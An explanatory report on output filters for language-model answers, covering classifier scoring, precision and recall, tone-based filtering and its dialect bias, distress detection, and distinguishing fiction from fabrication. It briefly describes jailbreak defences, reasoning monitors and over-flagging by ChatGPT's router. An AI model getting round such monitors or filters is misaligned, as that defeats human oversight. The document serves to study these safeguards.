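# Sentiment and summarisation filters on language-model outputs, and their limits

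## What is an output filter, and what is it asked to catch?

An output filter is a step that examines a language model's answer and passes, blocks or changes it before the user relies on it. A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and answers a written request, the prompt, by producing one word or piece of a word at a time. Some output filters are classifiers, which assign a text a score or a label such as "harmful". A sentiment classifier, for example, scores how positive or negative a text's tone is. Other filters are themselves language models. A summarising step replaces the answer with a shorter account of it, and a rewriting step turns an objectionable answer into one meant to be acceptable. Developers use filters against answers that could do harm, present fiction as fact, or make implausible claims.

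### The path of an answer

Suppose someone asks a household-advice service about a blocked drain, and the model drafts an answer that recommends bleach followed by an acid-based cleaner, a mixture that gives off chlorine gas. Before the user sees the draft, a filter scores it for harm and compares the score with a threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the service can block the draft and show a fixed refusal, edit the draft to remove the dangerous advice, or hold it for a person to review. Otherwise, the user sees the draft unaltered.

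Hu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing Where and How to Moderate*, tested systems of this kind at Microsoft. In their rewriting set-up, a second model rewrites a flagged answer once, the same filter scores the new version, and the system blocks it if the score is still too high. Passing the filter doesn't prove that the rewrite is safe. OpenAI described human review and other safeguards in the system card for GPT-5 (2025), a document on the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI may withhold output from users it has already flagged until its monitoring has finished, or interrupt an answer halfway, and experts on biological threats help review suspicious conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor can pause a conversation, and in some products the user then reads an explanation and chooses whether to resume.

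Chat services usually display an answer as the model generates it, so an output filter that needs the whole text must either make the user wait or retract words already on the screen. If the model can also send an email or run a program, the action may be finished before the filter has checked anything.

Output filters are one of several defences, which Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide in *YouthSafe* into changes to the training data, control inside the model, and filters on inputs and outputs. A prompt filter checks the request before the model runs, and in tests by Hu and colleagues it blocked far more conversations than a filter on answers did. Training alters the model so that it drafts fewer harmful answers, whereas an output filter leaves the model unchanged, so a company can attach one to a model it cannot retrain.

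The filter is meant to catch unacceptable outputs that training has not prevented. *BELLS-O* (2026), a benchmark for such systems, places output filters after the model's own refusals have failed. OpenAI reports that when specialists with doctorates in biology-related fields tried to extract dangerous information from GPT-5, the larger reasoning model answered acceptably 92.1% of the time without any filter, leaving the other 7.9% to the remaining safeguards. For the newer Astra model, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment (training a model to behave as intended) as the main protection against misbehaviour by the model, and monitoring as an additional layer.

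### Three targets that come apart

The drain advice is an example of harmful content. A model presents fiction as fact when a tenant asks for legal precedents and it supplies an invented court case, with parties, a year and a ruling. An example of an implausible claim is that an adult beginner can become fluent in Mandarin over a weekend.

An answer can be harmful, false or implausible without being either of the other two. Accurate instructions for making a weapon are harmful, but they are also true and plausible. An invented court case is false but deceives people because it is plausible, though the same paragraph in a novel would deceive nobody. The claim that a day on Venus lasts longer than a Venusian year sounds absurd but is true.

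A single score cannot measure all of these faults, because it ranks every answer on one scale. The weapon instructions should rank above the invented court case for harm, but below it for invention. A developer could still train a classifier to estimate the chance that an answer has any fault, and this might be enough for a service that blocks everything suspect. But the developer could not tell from that estimate which fault the answer had, and each fault needs a different remedy. The developer would need to withhold weapon instructions, label a story as a story, and check a strange claim against a source. The tolerable level of each fault also differs. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Data Security in Large Language Models*, treat hallucination, the production of false or invented content, as a separate risk from harmful output, and note that creative applications can tolerate more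 of it than medicine or finance can.

Even for harm, a single score loses information. OpenAI's Moderation API, an online classifier that other companies can call, returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, including harassment, violence and instructions for self-harm. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses the highest of these scores as its measure of harmfulness. None of the listed categories covers false or invented claims, so the fictitious court case could score close to zero on all of them.

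The verdict also depends on the rule behind the label. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) compares several rules. Under one, a text is unsafe if sensitive expressions are explicit, repeated, severe or dominant in it. Under another, it is unsafe only if it gives procedural detail that a reader could act on. A gory battle scene is unsafe under the first rule but safe under the second, while a calm, clinical set of instructions may be unsafe only under the second.

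### How a classifier turns text into a score

A classifier needs numbers to work on, so its first job is to encode the text. The simplest encoding gives each word in a vocabulary a 1 if it occurs in the text and a 0 if it does not. The classifier multiplies each of these by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the sum z into a probability p between 0 and 1 with the logistic function:

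p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A toy version of the classifier uses invented weights of 0.6 for "mix", 1.2 for "bleach", 1.4 for "ammonia", −2.0 for "never" and 0 for every other word, with a constant of −2.0. For the sentence "Mix bleach with ammonia", z is 1.2 and p is about 0.77. For "Never mix bleach with ammonia", z is −0.8 and p is about 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags the dangerous sentence and passes the warning. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes the classifier flag both sentences, and raising it to 0.8 makes it flag neither.

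In a real classifier, a training program sets the weights. It scores thousands of labelled texts and, after each batch, adjusts the weights to bring the scores closer to the labels. The toy classifier also wrongly gives "It never hurts to mix bleach with ammonia" the same 0.31 as the warning, because both contain the same four words. Modern classifiers reduce this problem by using a neural network to encode the whole text as hundreds or thousands of numbers that depend on word order and context, then applying the learned weights to those numbers. When the classifier is itself a language model, its score can be the probability it assigns to "unsafe" as the next word.

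A classifier's score can be read as a probability only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the texts it scores around 0.8 are harmful. Whoever sets the threshold for flagging a text decides which errors to accept, and outsiders cannot always inspect that threshold. OpenAI, for example, does not disclose the one that turns its Moderation API scores into a yes or no.

### Counting the errors

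Three rates describe how well a filter performs at a given threshold. Recall is the share of harmful answers that the filter flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are harmful. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so recall and the false positive rate rise or stay the same, and precision usually falls. OpenAI favoured recall over precision in the biology safeguards on GPT-5. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, the monitor that judges dangerous content reached a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7%, and the company accepts that the safeguards will sometimes block safe uses.

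A filter with a low false positive rate can still miss much of the harmful content. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared four moderation classifiers with general-purpose language models. The classifiers produced fewer false positives, but Meta's Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

Precision, unlike the other two rates, depends on how common harmful answers are. In an invented example, a model gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the filter has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%.

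| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless answers | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| All answers | 5,945 | 994,055 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 950 divided by 5,945, or about 16%. Roughly five flags in six are false alarms, even though the filter's recall and false positive rate look excellent. Better recall would hardly help, because precision would rise only to 16.7% even if the filter caught all 1,000 harmful answers. To reach 50% precision, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate to just under 0.1%, about a fifth of its current value.

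How bad 16% is depends on what the service does with flagged answers. If it blocks them, 4,995 users in a million lose a harmless answer, but the proportion of harmful answers among those that get through drops from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. Many developers would accept that trade-off. If the service sends flagged answers to reviewers, they read 5,945 answers to find 950 harmful ones.

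If harmful answers are ten times rarer, at 100 in the million, the same filter flags 95 of them and misses 5. It still flags about 5,000 harmless answers, so its precision falls to 1.9%. On a test set in which half the answers are harmful, its precision would be 99.5%. A precision figure from a laboratory test therefore means little unless we know what share of the test set is harmful.

Hu and colleagues replayed 150,454 inputs from a live product with a filter on the answers. The filter blocked 0.1143% of the exchanges, about 172, and in about 140 of those an automatic grader had labelled the user's prompt as safe. These figures don't measure the filter's precision, because the grader's labels apply to the prompts and privacy rules kept people from checking the texts. Hu and colleagues also used a smaller test set of 1,250 conversations, which people had labelled in full. Annotators wrote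 its prompts to include plenty of harmful requests, and 46 of the model's answers were harmful. The filter flagged 120 answers, of which only 16 were harmful, so its recall was 35% and its precision was 13%. At least 78 of the 104 false alarms were harmless replies to harmful prompts.

The gap can be even wider on social-media posts. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared human and model judgements on a random sample of posts. People flagged 2.4% of them. The model gemma3, given examples chosen to fit the context, flagged 55.1%, so its precision could be at most about 4% even if it caught every post that people flagged. Gemini3.5 flagged under 6% in every setting, which suggests that over-flagging on this scale comes from particular models and set-ups and that developers can avoid it.

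### From word lists to language models as judges

The simplest filters block any text that contains a term from a forbidden list. They need little computing power, and anyone can see why a text failed, but they also block a biology lesson about reproduction and let through a threat in polite language. Chen and colleagues describe recent systems that combine such rules with toxicity classifiers, which score how rude, hateful or abusive a text is likely to seem to readers, and with dedicated moderation models.

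Yu and colleagues trace learned filters from small models, such as support vector machines (which learn a boundary between two groups of labelled examples) and random forests (which take a vote among many decision trees), to online services such as Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation API. Later filters were made from language models. Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, and its successors are general models, already able to handle context and paraphrase, that were trained further to identify harmful content.

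Developers can also use a language model as a judge without training it specially, by giving it a policy in ordinary words and asking for a verdict. AutoDefense, a system that Chen and colleagues review, divides this task among several model calls with different roles. With three roles, it cut the success rate of a well-known jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals) on GPT-3.5 from 55.74% to 7.95%. However, each answer then needs several additional calls, which is slow and expensive at the scale of a public service. Trained filters also require extra computation. The first version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers added 23%, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

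Developers now often put a fast filter in front of a slower one. For GPT-5, OpenAI ran a fast classifier on all traffic to its reasoning models that decided only whether the content concerned biology. If it did, a slower reasoning model worked out which category of biological threat the answer fell into, if any, and whether the user could see it. The fast classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%, a sensible balance for a first stage, because a false alarm leads to one more check while a miss ends the inspection. The system is designed to check only for biological threats, so an invented court case would never reach the second stage.

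By 2026 there were more layers of safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, safety classifiers around the model, and later detection of misuse. It reports that GPT-5.6 had already gained classifiers that work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally. Astra added a monitor that follows the model's written reasoning and actions as it works, and can stop a task before there is a finished answer to filter. OpenAI warns users that these checks will occasionally slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no apparent connection to cybersecurity.

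## Does the tone of an answer show whether it is harmful?

Tone shows whether an answer is harmful only when the harm is in the tone itself, as with an insult. Dangerous advice can sound friendly, and an accurate account of a massacre will sound grim. Developers and researchers have nonetheless used sentiment and toxicity scores as proxies for harm.

### Why tone became a stand-in for harm

Tone is easy to score automatically, even in far more text than people could read. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) looked for toxic language in at least 80 gigabytes of web text used to train language models. They scored it with Perspective, Google's toxicity classifier, which was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Labelled examples for training classifiers are also plentiful. Two of the filters described below were trained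 on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments with people's toxicity ratings.

A tone classifier also needs only the answer, not the user's question, the earlier conversation or any facts about the subject, so a developer can attach it to almost any product. A practitioners' guide from the publisher Packt recommends using sentiment analysis after generation, alongside blocklists and profanity filters, to catch biased, incorrect or offensive outputs. Of these faults, sentiment is directly relevant only to offensiveness, since an incorrect answer can have any tone.

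Perspective's score estimates the probability that a text is toxic, which it defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. A text that scores 0.7 is therefore more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but not necessarily worse. A developer who raises the threshold flags only the texts most likely to be toxic, which may not be the most serious. Gehman and colleagues compared the scores with their own judgements on two samples of 100 texts. Agreement was 88% on web pages and 80% on text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

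### Four answers and one threshold

The table gives invented scores to four answers. The third answer is for someone who takes daily tablets for epilepsy. Stopping them suddenly could cause seizures.

| Answer | Harmful? | Negativity | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| An accurate account of a famine, with the number of children who died | No | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| "I'm so sorry about your father. Losing him must hurt terribly." | No | 0.71 | 0.06 |
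| "You've done brilliantly! Trust your body and stop the tablets today." | Yes | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| "Any wild mushroom that slugs eat is safe for people to eat." | Yes | 0.12 | 0.03 |

A sentiment filter that blocks everything above 0.6 for negativity gets all four answers wrong. It blocks the history and the condolences, and passes the medical advice about the tablets and the false claim about mushrooms. Raising the threshold to 0.95 lets the two harmless answers through, but the two dangerous ones still pass. Lowering it to 0.1 blocks the mushroom claim, but also both harmless answers. The filter blocks the medical advice only at a threshold so low that it blocks everything in the table.

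No threshold blocks both harmful answers and passes both harmless ones, because the harmless answers score as more negative than the harmful ones. Reversing the rule to block the most positive answers would sort these four correctly, but it would also block harmless text such as birthday greetings. The toxicity score does less damage because, at a threshold of 0.5, it passes all four answers. The user can read about the famine but has no protection from the two harmful answers. Catching those would require information about what the tablets are for and which mushrooms are poisonous.

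### The first toxicity filters on language models

Gehman and colleagues gave several models 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had them write 25 continuations of each. For 48% of the non-toxic openings, GPT-2 wrote at least one continuation that Perspective scored as toxic. Banning a list of swearwords and slurs reduced this only to 43%, so researchers had good reason to try classifiers that score the whole text.

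In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind tested such a classifier as an output filter. Their system drew up to four continuations from a language model and returned the first that the classifier scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. They measured the results with Perspective rather than with the filter's own classifier. The chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 44% to 5% after non-toxic openings, and from 87% to 31% after toxic ones. Human raters also found the filtered output less toxic.

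Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate continuations that Perspective had scored above 0.75, and after the strongest interventions most of these turned out to be false positives. In one version, they removed all but the least toxic 22% of the training documents. Of that model's continuations that still scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". A developer who then tightened the threshold further would have removed mostly harmless text, much of it about gay people.

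Perspective's scores and human ratings also differed when the openings varied by dialect. When the unfiltered model continued tweets in African American English, Perspective scored at least one continuation as toxic 72% of the time, compared with 59% for tweets in English associated with white Americans. Human raters, who saw 100 samples for each dialect, gave the two sets almost the same average toxicity, 0.11 and 0.10. The samples are small and the two measures differ, but the ratings provide little evidence that the continuations for one dialect were much more toxic.

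In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) examined what users lose when a model is made less toxic. One of their four methods was an output filter that generated ten continuations and returned the least toxic. Crowdworkers compared the results with ordinary GPT-2 output on 50 openings in each dialect studied, including African American English. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations were worse after openings in African American English, and the models tended to change the subject.

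Xu and colleagues trace this bias to the training data. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" occur often in the toxic examples, and a classifier that weighs words learns to give any text containing them a higher toxicity score, even a harmless sentence such as "I'm a gay man". Annotators unfamiliar with African American English also mislabel it as toxic. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of this evidence, cites a 2019 experiment in which Sap and colleagues told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet. This made the annotators significantly less likely to label the tweet offensive, which suggests that some of the bias comes from the labels themselves. Xu and colleagues point out that sentiment datasets are also often biased against certain racial groups, so sentiment filters can have the same problem.

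A developer could miss all this by relying on the usual measure of a language model's quality. That measure, the loss, is the average over a text's words or word pieces of −ln(probability), so it rises when the model finds real text less likely. Suppose a model writes a text x of n word pieces with probability p(x), and a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε. Rejecting some texts can only increase the share of those that remain, so the probability of x after filtering is at least ε·p(x). Welbl and colleagues derive from this a limit on how far a filter can raise the loss:

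increase in loss ≤ −ln(ε) / n

If ε is 0.01 and n is 100, the loss can rise by at most about 0.046, and the model's loss was 2.40. A filter could therefore discard 99 of every 100 texts that mention actresses and raise the loss on those texts by less than 2%. Finding this kind of bias requires comparing the filter's errors group by group.

### Dialect and identity in current moderation systems

Later audits have made that comparison and found the same pattern. In *How AI Fails* (2025), a teaching tool that demonstrates dialect bias, the classifier has a higher false positive rate for African American English than for standard American English at every threshold except the extremes. Moving the threshold between those extremes changes how many harmless posts the classifier flags in each dialect, but it does not remove the gap.

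*Lost in Moderation* (2025) audited five commercial moderation services and found that they rely heavily on group names. This leads them to over-flag harmless descriptions that contain words such as "Jews" or "Muslims", as well as counter-speech, in which someone repeats a hateful claim to reject it. It also leads them to miss hate speech that uses coded language and names no group, especially when it targets LGBTQ or disabled people. Adding training examples of slurs would do little to help the services catch these coded messages, because the messages don't contain slurs.

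Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested four general-purpose language models and four dedicated moderation systems on texts containing three slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. The baseline was Perspective, which Google is retiring. Members of those communities labelled each use as reclaimed or derogatory. No system agreed reliably with their labels, even though language models that follow a written policy can take context into account. All the systems did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed, and whether a system was designed for moderation made little difference.

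How much this matters for a filter on model answers depends on the product. The audits mainly concern what people write, and Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model shouldn't use reclaimed slurs, even where a member of the group safely could, because it has no identity of its own. That is reasonable for a general assistant's own voice, but it doesn't help a novelist who wants a line edit of dialogue in African American English or a student who wants a translation of a gay activist's speech. Those answers have to contain the user's material, and the filter will score it.

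### Young users

Yu and colleagues tested filters on 2,921 short exchanges between young people and AI systems. Real chats supplied 797 of these, and a language model generated the rest. Annotators judged 1,852 of the exchanges risky. Perspective flagged 23% of the risky exchanges. Its precision was 70%, which means it also flagged about 17% of the safe ones, so its flags were a poor guide to which exchanges were risky.

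A different threshold would not have fixed Perspective's poor performance. Yu and colleagues also report a measure that summarises precision across all levels of recall, on which Perspective scored 0.67. Random scores would get about 0.63, the proportion of risky exchanges in the test.

OpenAI's Moderation API raised few false alarms but caught only 4.6% of the risky exchanges. It missed 75% of those with toxic or abusive language and 99% of those with misinformation or inappropriate advice. Bad advice to a teenager usually sounds helpful, so it contains little of the hostile or explicit wording that such a system looks for.

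Yu and colleagues' classifier, YouthSafe, caught 89% of the risky exchanges, although they trained and tested it on parts of the same collection. It still missed some gentle ones. In one, a young person hopes to marry someone, and a delighted AI character replies that with enough effort the two may well end up married. The annotators counted this as undue influence. Another adult might call it harmless encouragement, and such disputable labels make subtle harm harder to measure. Each test item was a single exchange, so neither the filters nor the scores could account for influence that built up over weeks.

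### Distress

Emotional distress is a harder case, because a despairing message is more likely than a cheerful one to come from someone at risk. But distress is also a normal reaction to ordinary troubles, so a system has to distinguish ordinary distress from signs of risk.

*Lost in Delusion* (2026) had language models check each user message for delusional beliefs before replying, and accuracy depended heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B labelled as delusional 62% of the messages that expressed only distress, while OLMo-3-7B missed 80% of the delusional messages. The best model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.87, against 0.33 for OLMo.

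*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports on a safety classifier deployed in Ash, a mental-health chatbot. Among 20,000 sessions, clinicians confirmed 80 in which the classifier had missed suicidal thoughts or self-injury. In 77 of these, the chatbot had directed the user to a crisis line. In the other three, which involved self-injury, the user did not receive the full response. If Ash had relied on the classifier alone, none of the 80 sessions would have included the full response.

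A single message may give no sign of distress. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% of whom had used AI assistants for emotional support, companionship or social conversation. They often use the same assistants for work and study, and may reveal distress gradually during an ordinary task. OpenAI similarly notes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something else after earlier signs of distress. For example, a question about how many tablets come in a packet has no emotional tone, and neither does the answer. A filter that scores only the answer would pass it whatever the user had said earlier.

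### Languages other than English

*FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) reports that most moderation filters are designed mainly for English. Some of the multilingual ones rely on translations of existing English datasets, and translation can change what a label refers to. People who checked more than 200 of the paper's machine translations into Arabic rated their quality 4.49 out of 5 on average, but in one text "euthanasia" had become "medical abortion". A classifier trained on that translation with its original label would apply a judgement about euthanasia to medical abortion.

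Even a perfect translation doesn't settle whose standards apply. A model asked whether it is all right to eat frog meat may reply pleasantly that frog is safe and a delicacy. That answer would pass ordinary moderation standards, but it conflicts with dietary norms in many Arabic-speaking societies, and a filter couldn't detect the conflict from its tone. FanarGuard, a filter that Fatehkia and colleagues trained for Arabic and English, scores each answer separately for safety and cultural fit. On a new set of over 1,000 culturally sensitive questions, its scores differed from human ratings by 0.79 points on average, about as much as the raters differed from one another. This result is encouraging for a filter designed for one region, but it doesn't show how often English-based tone filters fail in Arabic, let alone in languages with less training data.

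### Where tone is the thing to measure

A tone classifier measures the right thing when the rule is about tone, as when a forum bans rudeness or a company doesn't want its customer-service bot to insult people. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?*, Chou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models the social network Bluesky's definition of rudeness and asked them to judge real posts. The models agreed with Bluesky's moderators on 84% to 91% of the posts. Two of the researchers labelled the same posts, and agreement among the human judges ranged from 83% to 92%. A model that agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other is about as accurate as the concept of rudeness allows.

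Emotional tone can also help a service decide how to handle a conversation, without treating emotion as a fault. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some conversations to a reasoning model, which takes longer to answer, when it detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had chosen. Later that month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced that the system worked message by message, the switch was temporary, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Turley referred to "sensitive and emotional topics", and The Decoder noted that this is a wider category than acute distress.

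This router chooses which model will write the answer, so it is not an output filter. It rests on a similar judgement about emotional content, but its mistakes do less harm than a block would, because a misjudged user still gets a reply. Some evidence also suggests that the switch can help. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that clinicians compared answers to difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesirable ones from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the older model that many users preferred.

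OpenAI has published far less about whether the router picks the right messages. Its October report gives no recall or false positive rate for the router. In the report, OpenAI acknowledges that it tolerates some false positives to improve recall when it looks for such conversations, and estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, a router that caught all of these messages and wrongly switched 1% of the others would make about 20 needless switches for each necessary one.

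Users have complained that the router switched models needlessly. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1, the thread drew more than 1,200 comments, many about the router. People said it had reacted to venting about work, to emotional remarks with no suicidal intent, and to violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Some found the replacement model cold. These complaints come from unusually committed users and can't establish an error rate, but they show that a false alarm can give someone who wanted sympathy after a bad day at work a more guarded reply from a model they didn't choose.

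## Can a filter tell fiction from fact?

One complaint about ChatGPT's router was that it reacted to violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons, where nobody was really hurt. A system that recognised the game as fiction could have ignored the violence. But a character in a story can also recite accurate instructions for making a weapon, which a reader could copy and use, and a filter that treats all fiction as safe will pass them. To catch such instructions without blocking battle scenes, a filter has to judge both whether a text is fiction and whether its content is still harmful inside a story.

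Fiction also differs from fabrication. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) draws on the literary theorist James Phelan's view that readers of fiction suspend disbelief but stay aware that someone invented the story for a purpose. The tenant who asked for precedents and received an invented court case does not know that it was invented.

### Why a model produces fiction when asked for fact

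Language models learn from text that includes a lot of fiction. Roland and So note that OpenAI and Google trained two early models, GPT and BERT, partly or wholly on some 7,000 novels. They also cite an investigation in *The Atlantic* that found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA were fiction. Training rewards a model for predicting the next words well, whether the document is an encyclopedia entry or a thriller.

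Hubinger and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, work out what follows if a language model is essentially a predictor. They compare the procedure that gathered the training text to a camera pointed at the world. The model predicts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far. A prompt can therefore establish only that certain words have appeared, not that they are true. Similarly, someone with a camera in a vault can tell the predictor that the picture shows a diamond, but not that the diamond is there.

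Their example of the resulting confusion is a document called "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)". The title could belong to a serious work on making AI systems behave as intended, or to an April Fools' joke, and the model has to continue it as one or the other. Bayes' rule gives the odds. For a text x in the prompt,

P(fiction | x) / P(fact | x) = [P(x | fiction) / P(x | fact)] × [P(fiction) / P(fact)]

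Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of the news articles in the training data are satire, and that a headline announcing a cure for the common cold appears on one in 1,000 satirical articles and one in a million real ones. The headline is then 1,000 times as likely on a satirical article as on a real one, but there are 99 real articles for every satirical one, so the odds are about 10 to 1 that the article is satire. A good predictor would usually continue it as satire, which doesn't help a reader who wanted medical news.

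Hubinger and colleagues recommend adding more observations to the prompt, such as detailed analysis from other sources. If such analysis accompanies real announcements 50 times as often as satirical ones, the odds of satire in the example fall to about 1 to 5. They also suggest training models on text tagged with its date and web address, so that a prompt can specify an article from a reliable site. But a tag is also text, and someone could fake it or mislabel the article. Hubinger and colleagues still consider the problem minor and expect that enough observations will solve it.

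Hubinger and colleagues informally tested text-davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, by showing it newspaper excerpts and asking whether they were genuine. It judged them badly. The model often rejected an article dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, and it could reject an article dated 2050 but accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report of snow in New York dated July. The researchers tentatively concluded that the model treated text about the future as fiction. The model is long out of date, so the test is weak evidence of what a current one would miss.

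The theory fits best before a model is trained on human ratings to become a chat assistant. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether a model still behaves as a pure predictor after that training. An assistant may also invent a court case for a simpler reason, because it has learned what legal citations look like without learning the relevant law.

A developer could have the model write several answers and choose among them. Hubinger and colleagues discuss majority voting over similar runs as a guard against a model that predicts the output of a hostile AI, but it could also be applied to unwanted fiction. If each of five independent answers has a 30% chance of being fiction, the majority will be fiction about 16% of the time. If the chance is 60%, that rises to 68%. Voting therefore strengthens whatever the prompt has already made likely, and it would make the satirical cold cure even harder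 to avoid.

They also propose a discriminator, a second model that judges whether a text is real. They would use it to screen the main model's prompts, or to choose which of that model's predictions about the future to use as training data. They argue that checking a text is often easier than producing one, which is encouraging for filters in general. But screening prompts works only if the discriminator is as good as the main model at telling real text from artificial text, and a discriminator applied to answers would need to be similarly good.

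### Recognising fiction by its style

People recognise fiction partly by its dialogue, past-tense narration and named characters. These cues separate a novel from a textbook, but memoirs and biographies have them too. In *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse*, Piper and Zhou (2024) instead measured how often 40 broad categories of meaning, such as verbs of perception and nouns for parts of the body, occurred in a text, and trained a random forest on these frequencies. On books published since 2001, it reached an F1 score of 0.97. It scored 0.96 at separating first-person novels from memoirs, and 0.99 at separating third-person novels from biographies.

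The strongest signs of fiction in these books were words for perception, bodies and physical contact. Novelists describe what a character saw and touched, perhaps because they can invent these details, while biographers seldom know them. Single pages from a historical library collection were harder to classify, with an F1 score of 0.89.

Most chatbot answers are much shorter than a book. Piper and Zhou also trained BERT on passages of one to five sentences, half of them from fiction. Its F1 score was 0.80 with one sentence and 0.90 with five. The five-sentence results imply that it labelled about 11% of the non-fiction passages as fiction. If 7% of an assistant's answers were fiction, a classifier with the same error rates would be right about only about 38% of the answers it labelled as fiction.

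Stories written by a language model were harder to identify. Piper and Zhou had GPT-4 write 100 stories in response to a plain request for a short story. They then asked for stories with many historical dates, groups instead of individual characters, and no descriptions of bodies. A classifier trained on pages from contemporary books recognised 67.5% of the first set as fiction and none of the second.

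When Piper and Zhou used folk tales as the training examples of fiction, the classifier recognised all the plain stories and 99.5% of the disguised ones. They conclude that even disguised stories are easy to detect with the right training data. But each of these test sets contained only fiction, so a classifier that labelled every text as fiction would have scored 100%. The experiment doesn't measure how often the folk-tale classifier would mistake a factual answer from GPT-4 for a story.

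A filter has a much easier task if it can also read the user's request. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models that users agreed to share. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the first three exchanges of a conversation and asked whether the user had requested fiction. They defined fiction broadly to include anything imaginative, speculative or not grounded in real-world facts. On 300 conversations that the researchers labelled by hand, o4-mini had 97% precision and 94% recall.

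A keyword search did far worse, although its total was close to the model's. Searching for "story", "dialogue", "script" and "scene" returned 35% of the conversations, and the model labelled 34% as fiction, but the two sets overlapped by only about half. The search picked up requests for computer scripts and missed questions such as "What if Arya was a Lady?", which asks for an alternative plot for a character in *Game of Thrones*.

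### When an invention reads like a report

A filter cannot detect an invented answer to a factual question by reading the request. The tenant asked for real precedents, so a classifier like the one Gupta and colleagues used would correctly find no request for fiction. The style of the answer would not help either, because a made-up ruling includes a court, a date and two parties, just as a real one does.

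The sentence "On 14 March the county court ordered the landlord to return the deposit" could come from an accurate report, a fabricated precedent or a novel. Because the words are the same, a filter that reads only the sentence must give it the same score in every case. If half of its appearances are accurate and half are fabricated, the filter will be wrong half the time whether it blocks the sentence or passes it. More training examples cannot lower this error rate, because the difference lies in whether a court made the order.

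A longer fabrication gives a filter more to examine, and a careless one may contradict itself. But better models contradict themselves less often, and they learn from fiction how to invent plausibly. Roland and So describe the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher's account of names in novels, in which a character's name refers to nobody but suggests a region, a class, an ethnic group and a family history. An invented expert in an invented news report can be convincing in the same way, with a suitable surname and a post at a suitable university. To catch the invention, a filter would have to check whether the expert exists, which means checking evidence instead of style.

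Fiction written in a plain style can read like fact. A user who asks for a mock news report for a novel should get one, and a filter with access to the request can classify it as fiction. The service could also label the report as invented. But if the user posts it elsewhere without the label, new readers can't tell from the text alone whether it was written as fiction or to deceive.

### What a story changes about harm

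A fictional frame removes harms that depend on the reader's belief. For example, a character's claim that the moon landing was faked is not an assertion to readers who know they are reading a story. Insults also change, since one character's abuse of another is not aimed at the reader. Instructions stay just as dangerous in fiction, because the harm comes from using them.

Tone classifiers miss this distinction. In WildChat, 35% of the fiction conversations carried a toxicity label, meaning that OpenAI's Moderation API or Detoxify, another toxicity classifier, had flagged at least one message from the user or the model. Gupta and colleagues' counts imply that only 7% of the other conversations carried the label, and that fiction accounted for 71% of all labelled conversations.

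WildChat is not typical of chatbot use. The service was free and required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted explicit material. Of the users who requested fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Counting only one conversation per user reduces fiction's share of the collection from 34% to 7.1%. The toxicity labels don't distinguish a villain's threats from content that would be harmful in any setting.

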